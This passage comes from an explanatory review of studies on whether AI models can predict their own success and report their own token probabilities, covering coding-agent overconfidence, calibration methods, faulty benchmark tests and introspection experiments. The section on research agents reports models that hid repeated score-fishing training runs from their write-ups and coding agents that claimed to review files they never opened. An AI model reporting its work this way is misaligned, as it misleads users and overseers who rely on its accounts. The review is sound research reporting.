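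The forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the reviews made after it, even though the reviewer could see the finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The first forecast gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on. The reviewer found the finished patch's logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

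The evidence for this plausible account is weak. Gemini succeeded on only 22 tasks, the intervals overlap almost completely, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The direction was the same for all three models, but they worked on the same 100 tasks, so their results aren't three independent tests.

The design is also only partly a test of self-prediction. The second agent has the same network as the first but none of its working context, so it judges the patch much as an outside reviewer would. Kaddour and colleagues swapped patches between GPT and Gemini on 25 tasks to check whether the overconfidence came from models favoring their own work. GPT's patches received average success estimates of 74% from GPT and 91% from Gemini, while Gemini's received 51% from GPT and 72% from Gemini. Both models therefore gave higher estimates to GPT's patches, which may have been better,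 and both were overconfident about each set.

### Does Claude gain or lose confidence?

Kaddour and colleagues also had the second agent read the record of the work after a quarter, half and three quarters of its steps.

| Model | Estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
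| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Confidence fell on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, a pattern the researchers call "cold feet". The drop was little use as a warning of failure, because the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). Gemini's AUROC improved, but it had so few successes that the improvement is uncertain.

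These results seem to contradict Barkan and colleagues, who found that Claude models grew more confident as they worked, but the two experiments measured progress differently. In the later study, every run was by definition unfinished at the 75% mark, so the reader was judging incomplete work. In the earlier study, models rarely needed all 70 calls, so the averages for late steps consist largely of estimates carried forward from finished tasks. Claude's figures in the later study suggest that this difference matters, since its average estimate was 17% at the three-quarter mark and 61% once a reviewer saw the finished patch.

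The prompts differed too. Barkan and colleagues asked the working model about its remaining calls and told it that 70 calls was more than the task strictly needed. Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which encourages doubt. The studies also used different Claude models and different tasks. Asking both questions about the same runs would be the obvious way to find out which difference matters, but no one seems to have done this.

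The two studies agree more closely on ranking. Claude's estimates separated successes from failures best early in the work, and later evidence made them worse at this.

### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues changed the review prompt to tell the reviewer to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate, instead of asking whether the patch was correct. They argue that an ordinary reviewer collects reasons to approve a patch and seldom tries to break it.

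A task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how the new prompt can help. The patch, which failed, added one identifier to a list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer concluded that this looked right and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

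On average, the new prompt lowered overconfidence from 39 points to 26 for GPT, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Lowering every estimate equally would also reduce overconfidence, but it wouldn't improve the ranking. The new estimates carry new information only if the reviewer lowers them more for failures than for successes. Kaddour and colleagues measured the drops for failures and successes separately.

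| Model | Drop on successes | Drop on failures | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The bug hunt lowered all of GPT's success estimates by about the same amount. It seems to have given Gemini and Claude some information about the patches, but the difference between the drops in their estimates is not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

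If all a prompt does is lower the estimates, a formula can do the job more cheaply. Platt scaling is a standard one. It takes a stated estimate $s$ and replaces it with

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers that make a set of recorded outcomes most probable. Changing $b$ moves all the estimates up or down, and changing $a$ spreads them out or squeezes them together. As long as $a$ is positive, the order stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug hunt only reached 0.30.

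An ECE of 0.01 is less impressive than it looks. An AUROC of 0.58 means that GPT's estimates barely distinguish the tasks it solves from the ones it fails, so most of the corrected estimates probably lie close to its overall success rate of 35%, which is enough to produce a low ECE. Kaddour and colleagues also don't mention testing the correction on a separate set of tasks, and a formula usually does best on the data used to fit it.

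Using each model's success rate as its estimate every time would have given better Brier scores than the bug-hunting prompt for all three models: 0.23 rather than 0.31 for GPT, 0.17 rather than 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.20 rather than 0.26 for Claude. The prompt is still useful to someone who has no past results to fit a correction to. It may also be useful for Claude, where it might improve the ranking.

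### When the tests are wrong

In all these figures, success means passing the hidden tests. A model that writes a correct patch and gives it a 90% chance of success will wrongly count as overconfident if the patch fails a faulty test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that a benchmark's tests can reject a correct patch. Engineers audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

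That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the set. Even if a model had written correct patches for all of them and the tests had rejected every one, these faults would account for only about 16 percentage points of overconfidence in Barkan and colleagues' experiment.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Most of the faults it describes would make good patches fail, but some tests check too little and let incomplete patches pass.

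Broken tasks could account for some of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured. As a rough calculation, suppose 30 of their 100 tasks were broken and rejected every patch. GPT's 35 successes would then all be among the 70 sound tasks, a success rate of 50%. If GPT also wrote correct patches for half of the broken tasks, its real success rate was 50% and its overconfidence was 23 points instead of 38. The last column shows the extreme case, in which the model wrote a correct patch for every broken task.

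| Model | Measured overconfidence | Same success rate on broken tasks | Every broken task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 38 points | 23 points | 8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points | 46 points | 25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points | 22 points | 4 points |

The extreme case is hard to believe, since GPT would have to solve every broken task and only half of the sound ones. The middle column probably also overstates the effect, because models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks and so must pass some of the broken ones. Bad tests might therefore explain about a third of the measured overconfidence for GPT and Claude, and less for Gemini.

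They explain even less of the poor ranking. In the middle case, 15 of GPT's 65 recorded failures were really correct patches. Comparing a recorded success with one of these means comparing two good patches, which comes out "right" half the time. If $A$ is the AUROC measured against the true outcomes, then

$$0.58 = \tfrac{50}{65}A + \tfrac{15}{65}\times 0.5$$

and $A$ is about 0.60. This assumes that the reviewer can't tell which tasks have bad tests. Better tests would make GPT look less overconfident, but hardly any better at picking out its failures.

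OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified from memory. A model that remembers a fix is right to be confident, but its estimate on that task is poor evidence of how well it would predict its success on unfamiliar tasks.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

Both experiments used one attempt per task, so every AUROC compares attempts at different tasks. A model could score well just by recognising which tasks are hard. That would help someone decide which tasks to delegate, but someone watching an agent work wants to know whether that particular run is going wrong.

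Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example of the difference. An agent attempted two tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures makes 100 pairs. The predictor rates the success higher in 81 pairs and lower in one. The other 18 pairs are ties, because both attempts are at the same task, and each tie counts as half. The predictor's AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though it uses no information about any particular run.

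Published failure predictors for coding and other agents often have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. An AUROC is calculated from pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. In the collections of repeated attempts that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of these pairs compared different tasks or different models. When they compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, predictors working early in the run had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. Stopping runs early was worthwhile only at AUROCs of about 0.84 to 0.93 or higher. Predictors that read the models' internal activations did little better early in the run.

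Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found the same in 147,002 records of coding agents. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors were no better than chance at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task (AUROCs of about 0.50). In their main collection, 87.5% of the runs had already run a test by then, and 32.8% had edited code. The AUROC in that collection reached 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when 23% of the runs were still going.

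They also replayed the records to test using the predictions to decide which runs to abandon and restart. With a limit of 75,000 tokens per task, letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens than any restart rule they tried. In one setting, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while restarting the lower-scoring half of the runs solved 20.7%.

These predictors were outside programs, mostly small ones, and none of the studies asked the working agent for its own estimate. An agent might notice something about its own run that a small classifier misses, but the AUROCs reported by Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues can't show whether this happens. Even the rise in Gemini's AUROC to 0.64 halfway through the work might only mean that hard tasks had become easier to recognize as hard. Testing this would require collecting an agent's estimates over many attempts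 at the same task and comparing those from successful attempts with those from failed ones.

### Research agents and their reports

Agents that carry out research projects also overrate their work. Nobody asked these agents for a probability, so the evidence comes from their remarks and final reports. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) removed the new method from each of five machine-learning papers and had an agent based on GPT-5 try to beat the older methods. It succeeded in one of 15 runs. In a related run, in which the agent also had a hint about the missing method, it wrote that its pipeline was "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the older method. Garikaparthi and colleagues note that such remarks tended to follow a change to the code or the launch of a new job, before any result had come back.

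An agent can also give an inflated report when it has the information to give an accurate one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Better calibration would not have fixed these reports, because the models already had the information they left out.

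Coding agents leave things out of much simpler reports. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files and compared their reports with records of what they had opened. The agent skipped some files in two thirds of the runs, and in about four fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with these misleading reports as in runs where they covered every file.

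R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes another experiment, in which agents had to review their own research papers before submitting them. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own reviews never recommended acceptance and were mostly "weak reject". Human experts rejected the paper outright, so the self-reviews were too generous but mostly reached the right decision. However, the agents' final reports cited the most lenient of the outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

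## Asking a model what probability it gives to a word

Anyone who can run a model can compare the token probabilities it reports with those it computed. Experiments have found little evidence that models without special training can report these probabilities. Part of the difficulty is how the network passes information from one word to the next.

### What a later answer can draw on

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token of a text through a stack of layers. Every position in the text has a vector, and each layer updates it with information from that position and the earlier ones. The step that fetches information from earlier positions is called attention. In a network of $L$ layers, let $x_t^{(\ell)}$ be the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out some rescaling,

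$$x_s^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\bigl(x_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,x_s^{(\ell-1)}\bigr), \qquad z_t = U x_t^{(L)}$$

where $F_\ell$ is the computation in layer $\ell$, $z_t$ is the list of logits at position $t$, and $U$ holds the learned vectors for the tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose a text contains the words "The keys to the cabinet", and a user later asks what probability the model gave to "are" as the next word. The model computed that probability at "cabinet", position $t$, and writes its answer at a later position $s$. By the first formula, layer $\ell$ at position $s$ can use the vector that layer $\ell-1$ produced at "cabinet". The model can therefore use every vector from "cabinet" in its answer except the top one, $x_t^{(L)}$, which is used only to compute the logits. The logits and the probabilities never go back into the network.

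In principle, the network could recalculate the top vector from the vectors one layer down, but position $s$ can't read those until its own last layer, when it has almost no computation left. Vectors from lower layers are available sooner but hold a less finished prediction. In a network of 24 layers, position $s$ can read the vector from layer 20 in layer 21, which leaves four layers to turn it into an answer. A model that writes some reasoning first gets another pass through the layers with each token it writes.

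Vectors from lower layers can already contain much of the prediction. The logit lens applies $U$ to one of these vectors to show which token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. For some tokens, the top prediction stops changing well before the last layer, so it could already be in a vector that later positions have access to.

Finding the most likely token is still easier than stating its probability. To write "45%", the network would have to estimate the logit of "are", compare it with the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary (128,000 in one small model), and turn the result into digits. Ordinary training gives it no practice at this, since books and web pages don't contain the probabilities a model assigned while reading them. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, argues for these reasons that models can't accurately report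 internal quantities without further training, even though those quantities are available to them.

A model can also compute a probability again. If it repeats "The keys to the cabinet" in its answer, the network produces a new distribution after "cabinet", which may differ from the first because different text comes before the phrase. The model can then name a likely next word by continuing the sentence, but to state a percentage, it must still convert the probability into digits.

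Temperature and sampling filters act outside the network, so they don't change the vectors the model can use when it later answers. In the refund example, a model could at best report 0.637 for looking up the order, even if a temperature of 0.5 had raised the chance of that choice to 0.869. A filter can also reduce a token's chance of selection to zero without changing the vectors. It is therefore only fair to ask the model for the probability at temperature 1, before any filtering.

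Finally, a model could answer correctly without using its own probabilities. Anyone who knows English can tell that "are" is more likely than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used its own probabilities.

### Questions and direct measurements

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) introduced the comparison between a model's answers and the probabilities it computes. Hu and Levy were interested in linguistics. Other researchers had asked chatbots whether sentences were grammatical and drawn conclusions about what the models knew of English. Hu and Levy suspected that such questions also tested the models' ability to report that knowledge.

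Hu and Levy's direct method gives the model the start of a sentence and reads the probabilities of possible next words. Their prompted method puts the same words inside a question, such as "What word is most likely to come next?", and reads the probabilities of the possible answers. Neither method requires the model to output a number. Hu and Levy reason that if a model did the prompted task perfectly, the probability of "is" would be the same under both methods, and so would the probability of "are".

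They tested six models, three small ones from Google's Flan-T5 family and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing the more plausible of two last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview")
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- choosing the better of two sentences

The direct method was nearly always more accurate. The two methods agreed less as the task and wording became less like next-word prediction. They agreed most when the sentence came at the end of the prompt, where the model could answer just by continuing it.

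Hu and Levy's standard for a perfect answer is debatable. "What word is most likely to come next?" has one right answer, so a model that gave "are" a probability of 0.7 after the sentence could reasonably give it nearly 1 after the question. The two models of the biased coin in the first section differ in the same way, since one reports the odds and the other makes the best guess. Testing whether the model favors the same word in both cases is therefore fairer than testing whether it favors that word by the same amount.

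Even if a model's answers agreed well with its actual probabilities, this would not show that the answers depend on those probabilities. The two would also agree if both simply followed ordinary English usage.

### A model and its near twins

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by checking whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. They used 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and gave them no extra training. All three researchers also helped write *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, discussed in the first section.

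The first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, most of which differ in a single feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. For each pair, the researchers measured how much more probable the model found sentence $S_1$ than sentence $S_2$:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They then showed the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better. They did this twice, with $S_1$ first in prompt $p_1$ and second in prompt $p_2$, and averaged the two preferences:

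$$\Delta\text{Meta} = \tfrac12\left[\log\frac{P(\text{"1"}\mid p_1)}{P(\text{"2"}\mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{"2"}\mid p_2)}{P(\text{"1"}\mid p_2)}\right]$$

Averaging removes the effect of any habit of picking the first option. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.8 and "2" a probability of 0.2 when $S_1$ comes first, and 0.4 and 0.6 when $S_1$ comes second. It prefers $S_1$ both times, but more strongly when $S_1$ is option 1. The two logarithms are 1.39 and 0.41, so their average, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, is 0.90.

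The question had eight versions. Five were about the quality of the English and three were about the model's own behaviour, for example "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?" Three of the eight, including one about behaviour, showed the sentences one at a time instead of side by side.

Next, Song and colleagues correlated each model A's answers, over all the sentence pairs, with the measured probabilities of each model B, including A itself. A model's answers should predict its own probabilities fairly well even without self-knowledge, because no other model resembles it more. So the researchers also measured how similar each pair of models was, by correlating their $\Delta\text{Direct}$ values, and checked whether A's answers correlated with its own probabilities more strongly than similarity would explain.

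The models answered the grammar questions well, so they understood the questions. But on the 294 pairs where at least 5% of the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Models predicted themselves no better than they predicted closely related models. After the adjustment for similarity, they predicted themselves slightly worse than expected.

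The second experiment tested word prediction on four sets of 1,000 items. The model had to choose between two endings for a text, such as "marriage" and "fielder" for a sentence about Van Gogh proposing. Two sets came from Wikipedia and recent news. The other two contained grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, where neither ending is correct and general knowledge is of little use. If a model could access its own probabilities, its advantage over an outsider should be clearest on these last two sets. Song and colleagues found no advantage in any of the four.

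The closest comparisons were between OLMo models trained on the same data in different random orders. The table shows the average correlation between one OLMo model's answers and another's probabilities, and how much the correlation differed when both came from the same model.

| Material | With another OLMo model | Difference for the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, disputed pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
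| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the differences is statistically significant.

### What the twin test can detect

The test is less sensitive than it looks. Suppose that model A really does read its own probabilities, so that its answers are its $\Delta\text{Direct}$ values plus random noise. Then the correlation between A's answers and B's probabilities is

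$$r_{AB} = r_{AA} \times \rho_{AB}$$

where $r_{AA}$ is the correlation between A's answers and its own probabilities, and $\rho_{AB}$ is the similarity of the two models. This is a straight line in $\rho_{AB}$, with no jump where B is A. An analysis that adjusts for similarity would find no advantage for the model itself, even though this model has exactly the access that the researchers were looking for.

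The near twins have a related problem. If $r_{AA}$ is 0.15 and two siblings have a similarity of 0.95, real access would give the model an advantage of only $0.15 \times 0.05$, or 0.0075. The differences in the table are about that size and are too small to tell apart from chance.

Comparisons with unrelated models provide better evidence. On the disputed grammar pairs, the published regression coefficients imply an average correlation of about 0.135 between a model's answers and its own probabilities, and about 0.105 between its answers and an unrelated model's probabilities. They also imply an average similarity of only about 0.2 between the probabilities of unrelated models. If the answers came from the model's own probabilities, their correlation with an unrelated model's probabilities should have been about $0.2 \times 0.135$, or 0.03, but it was more than three times as high. The answers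 seem to come mainly from knowledge that the models share, such as what counts as good English.

The accuracy results support the same conclusion. In models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, the probabilities identified the grammatical sentence more accurately than the answers did, but in larger models the answers were more accurate. A model that only reported its own probabilities could hardly be more accurate than those probabilities, so the larger models must have been using something else.

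The choice between "1" and "2" also cannot explain the low correlations. A model with perfect access might give the right number with full confidence each time, which would show only which sentence it gives the higher probability. If the $\Delta\text{Direct}$ values followed a normal distribution around zero, their correlation with such answers would still be $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8.

### Asking for the number itself

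None of these questions asked for a probability. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks about a model's own behaviour, and one of them, LOGIT-ESTIMATION, does ask for a probability. It uses multiple-choice questions about social bias. One question describes two men in a clothing store and asks which was uninterested in fashion, with "Not enough information" as a third option.

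The researchers first had the model answer a question with a single letter and recorded the probability of each letter. In a separate conversation, they showed it the same question and asked for either its second most likely answer or the difference in probability between its two most likely answers, where 0 means a tie and 1 means that one answer has all the probability.

If a model gives the three letters probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the true difference is 0.5. A reply of 0.9 is off by 0.4 and scores $1 - 0.4^2$, or 0.84. For the second question, only the letter with probability 0.2 scores a point. The task score is the average of the two parts, and a reply in the wrong format gets the lowest possible score.

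Zeng and colleagues then subtract the score of a simple rule that always gives the model's average difference and its most common second letter, whatever the question. A positive result, which they call skill, means the model's replies contain some information about the particular question.

They don't list the skill for LOGIT-ESTIMATION separately, but they give each model's average skill over the other nine tasks and over all ten. If the nine scores are the same in both averages, the skill on LOGIT-ESTIMATION is ten times the second average minus nine times the first, to within about 0.01.

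| Model | Average of nine tasks | Average of ten tasks | Implied skill on LOGIT-ESTIMATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.077 | 0.067 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.056 | 0.048 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.107 | 0.090 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.147 | 0.123 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.085 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | −0.020 | −0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.039 | −0.33 |

Zeng and colleagues explain the lower averages by the strength of the simple rule, which leaves little room for a high skill score. But all seven models scored below the rule, which is a worse result than that explanation suggests. Someone who knew only a model's usual figures would have described its probabilities better than the model did.

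The format may explain some of this. In transcripts from the start of its later training, GPT-OSS-20B often ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no answer, and each missing answer would count as a complete failure. The two conversations also differ, because the recorded probabilities come from an immediate one-letter reply, while models that reason can work out the right answer before they estimate. In one transcript from the training runs, GPT-OSS-20B decides which option is correct and concludes that the difference is "likely 1.0". That is a reasonable guess about a confident model, but GPT-OSS-20B inferred it from the question.

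Geiping put the question about words more directly, picking out a token in the conversation, such as "cat", and asking how probable the model had found the token that followed it. The answer is a whole percentage from 0 to 99. A second question asks for the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 2 bits when four tokens share it equally. The refund example has an entropy of about 1.4 bits at temperature 1.

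Geiping aimed to train models to answer such questions. The paper gives no scores from before the training and reports only that success was low at first, because the models had never seen questions of this kind. For a model called LFM2.5-8B-A1B, the table gives the scores to beat, which are the percentages of exactly right answers from three strategies that don't use the model's internal state.

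| Strategy | Token probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| Always give the most common answer | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| Give the most common answer for that token | 26.3% | 21.8% |

An untrained model could thus answer about a quarter of the token-probability questions correctly by repeating one well-chosen number. Knowing which token the question refers to does not improve accuracy for probability and improves it by only three points for entropy. These are weak baselines, though, because none of them uses the rest of the text. An outside reader who saw the whole passage could tell that "The archer released the" has few good continuations, and would probably do better.

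### How far the negative result reaches

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models, because the test needs the computed probabilities, which many companies don't release. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 for this reason. OpenAI also stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might succeed where the models they tested failed. Those models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published results from the same test on the leading models of 2026.

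A badly chosen question could also hide an ability. Hu and Levy conclude from their results that a model that answers wrongly may still have the relevant information in its probabilities. They were replying in part to the linguist Roni Katzir, who argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its errors can't be blamed on circumstances as a tired person's can. When the question is about token probabilities, the information is certainly in the model, since the model computes them, so a wrong answer can only mean that the information didn't reach the reply.

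Song and colleagues reduced the risk by using several wordings, but their main analysis averages over all of them. If only the three questions about the model's own behaviour had worked, the other five would have diluted the effect. High accuracy on the grammar questions doesn't rule this out, because the models could have understood "better English" without understanding "more likely to produce". Zeng and colleagues tested six leading models on five of their other tasks and found that rephrasing the question or changing the answer format moved the average score by at most 0.02 out of 1. They did not test LOGIT-ESTIMATION this way.

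Examples might matter more than wording. None of the experiments on untrained models, meaning those not trained to report their probabilities, showed the model any of its own past probabilities, so it had no way to learn what a typical value looks like or how to express one. Twenty examples made the badly calibrated P(True) scores of Kadavath and colleagues reasonable. An obvious next test would be to show a model twenty words with the probabilities it gave them, ask about new words, and give the same examples to a different model as a comparison. Geiping's models learned to report some of these quantities after training on them, which suggests that untrained models are limited more by a lack of practice than by the lack of a path from the internal vectors to the answer.

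## Where a stated confidence comes from

A model that can't report the probability of a single word may still be able to state its confidence in an answer. When it writes "I am 80% sure", the number could come from the token probabilities behind the answer, from a separate assessment of the answer, or from a tendency to write 80%. Experiments from 2026 show signs of all three, but the stated confidence is only weakly linked to the token probabilities.

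### Two scores for one answer

Kim and Kang ran the experiment described in the first section to compare two measures of confidence. Each model gave its best guess and its stated confidence in the same reply. The other measure, the token score, is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $n$ tokens:

$$c_{\text{tok}} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

Taking the $n$th root stops long answers from scoring low just because they multiply more probabilities together.

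Suppose a researcher prompts a model for a short guess about where Sydney is, and it outputs "New South Wales" with a stated confidence of 80%. The answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.96, so their product is 0.432, and the cube root of that is 0.756. If the researcher measures the same answer after the question alone, the probability of "New" as the first token drops to 0.05, because a chat model would usually open with a full sentence there ("Sydney is in…"). The other two probabilities stay the same.

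| Text before the answer | First token | Product | Geometric mean | Difference from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a short guess | 0.50 | 0.432 | 0.756 | 4 points |
| Question alone | 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.351 | 45 points |

The drop has nothing to do with where Sydney is. It comes from the model's preference for full sentences.

Kim and Kang found effects of this size in real models, across 20 combinations of a model and a question set. When they measured token scores after the bare question, the AUROCs of token scores and stated confidence differed by an average of 0.145. Measuring token scores after the original prompt instead changed that difference by an average of 0.189. The token scores' AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. A researcher with the same answers and stated numbers could therefore conclude that stated confidence is a better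 or a worse guide than token scores to which answers are right. In eight of the 20 combinations, the ranking of the two measures reversed by a statistically clear margin.

Most of the change came from an instruction to give only a short guess, which doesn't mention confidence. That would make sense if the instruction removes the competition from full sentences, as in the Sydney example. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral. They recommend that a model score its own answers under the same prompt that produced them, although token scores measured that way were too high on average in all 20 combinations.

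They also tested what affects the stated confidence by writing an answer into the model's reply and having the model add only the probability. A correct answer received on average 0.056 more than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs it received less. Wording mattered more. On one set of trivia questions, replacing an accepted alternative form of the correct answer with the standard one raised the stated confidence by 0.114. Gross errors did lower the stated confidence, which averaged only 0.183 for answers taken from unrelated questions.

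### How closely the two scores agree

On multiple-choice questions, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability is about 0.3 to 0.4, so each measure accounts for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in the other (the correlation squared). Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found this correlation in four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

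In translation, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities is close to zero. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, studied translations from English into five languages by two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. They asked each model about its confidence in five ways and correlated the replies with the probabilities of the tokens in the translation. The table gives the average rank correlations.

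| What the model had to give | Aya23 | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| A number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| A label for each word, such as "fairly certain" | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| A number for each token | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| A label for each token | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| A list of doubtful passages | 0.04 | 0.11 |

This is partly because good alternatives split the probability, as the different openings did in the Australian example. A model that gives "begin" and "start" 0.5 each can still be right to state 95% confidence in either. It was also hard for the models to report on themselves, because Marashian and colleagues asked about the words in a separate conversation and did not tell the model that the translation was its own. These correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can recall how sure it was while translating.

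Neither measure was good at finding the errors that human annotators had marked. Marashian and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged tokens that were errors. For Llama3-70B, token probability scored 0.12 and a number for each word scored 0.16. Two measures this weak can easily disagree. Since they seem to pick up different things, combining them might catch more errors than either alone.

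### Round, high numbers

Both translation models could have given any number from 0 to 1, but they gave only multiples of 0.1. About 97% of Aya23's word ratings were multiples of 0.2.

Stated confidence can also stay high when accuracy collapses. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that accepts images, to identify the dishes in 100 photographs, with four options for each. Ferdous then repeated the test with blurred, darkened, tilted and otherwise altered versions. The model's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On the darkest photographs, it got 22% right, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87.

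Ferdous concludes that token probability is the better warning of an error. The model seldom made errors, so it matters how many each comparison is based on.

| Photographs | Errors, of about 100 | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderately dark | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
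| Darkest | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability did much better in the first four rows, which contain 29 errors in total. It had no advantage in the last row, which has far more errors than the others combined. The title's claim that these models "know when they are wrong" therefore holds for mild damage at most.

The round, high numbers probably come partly from the decoder, though nobody seems to have isolated the cause. Suppose that after one answer a model gives "90" a probability of 0.9 and "50" a probability of 0.1, and after another it gives them 0.55 and 0.45. A greedy decoder writes 90 both times. Averaging the possible numbers, weighted by probability, would give 86 for the first answer and 72 for the second, so the model's distribution contains a difference that can't be seen in the written number. Kim and Kang used greedy decoding, and so did Ferdous.

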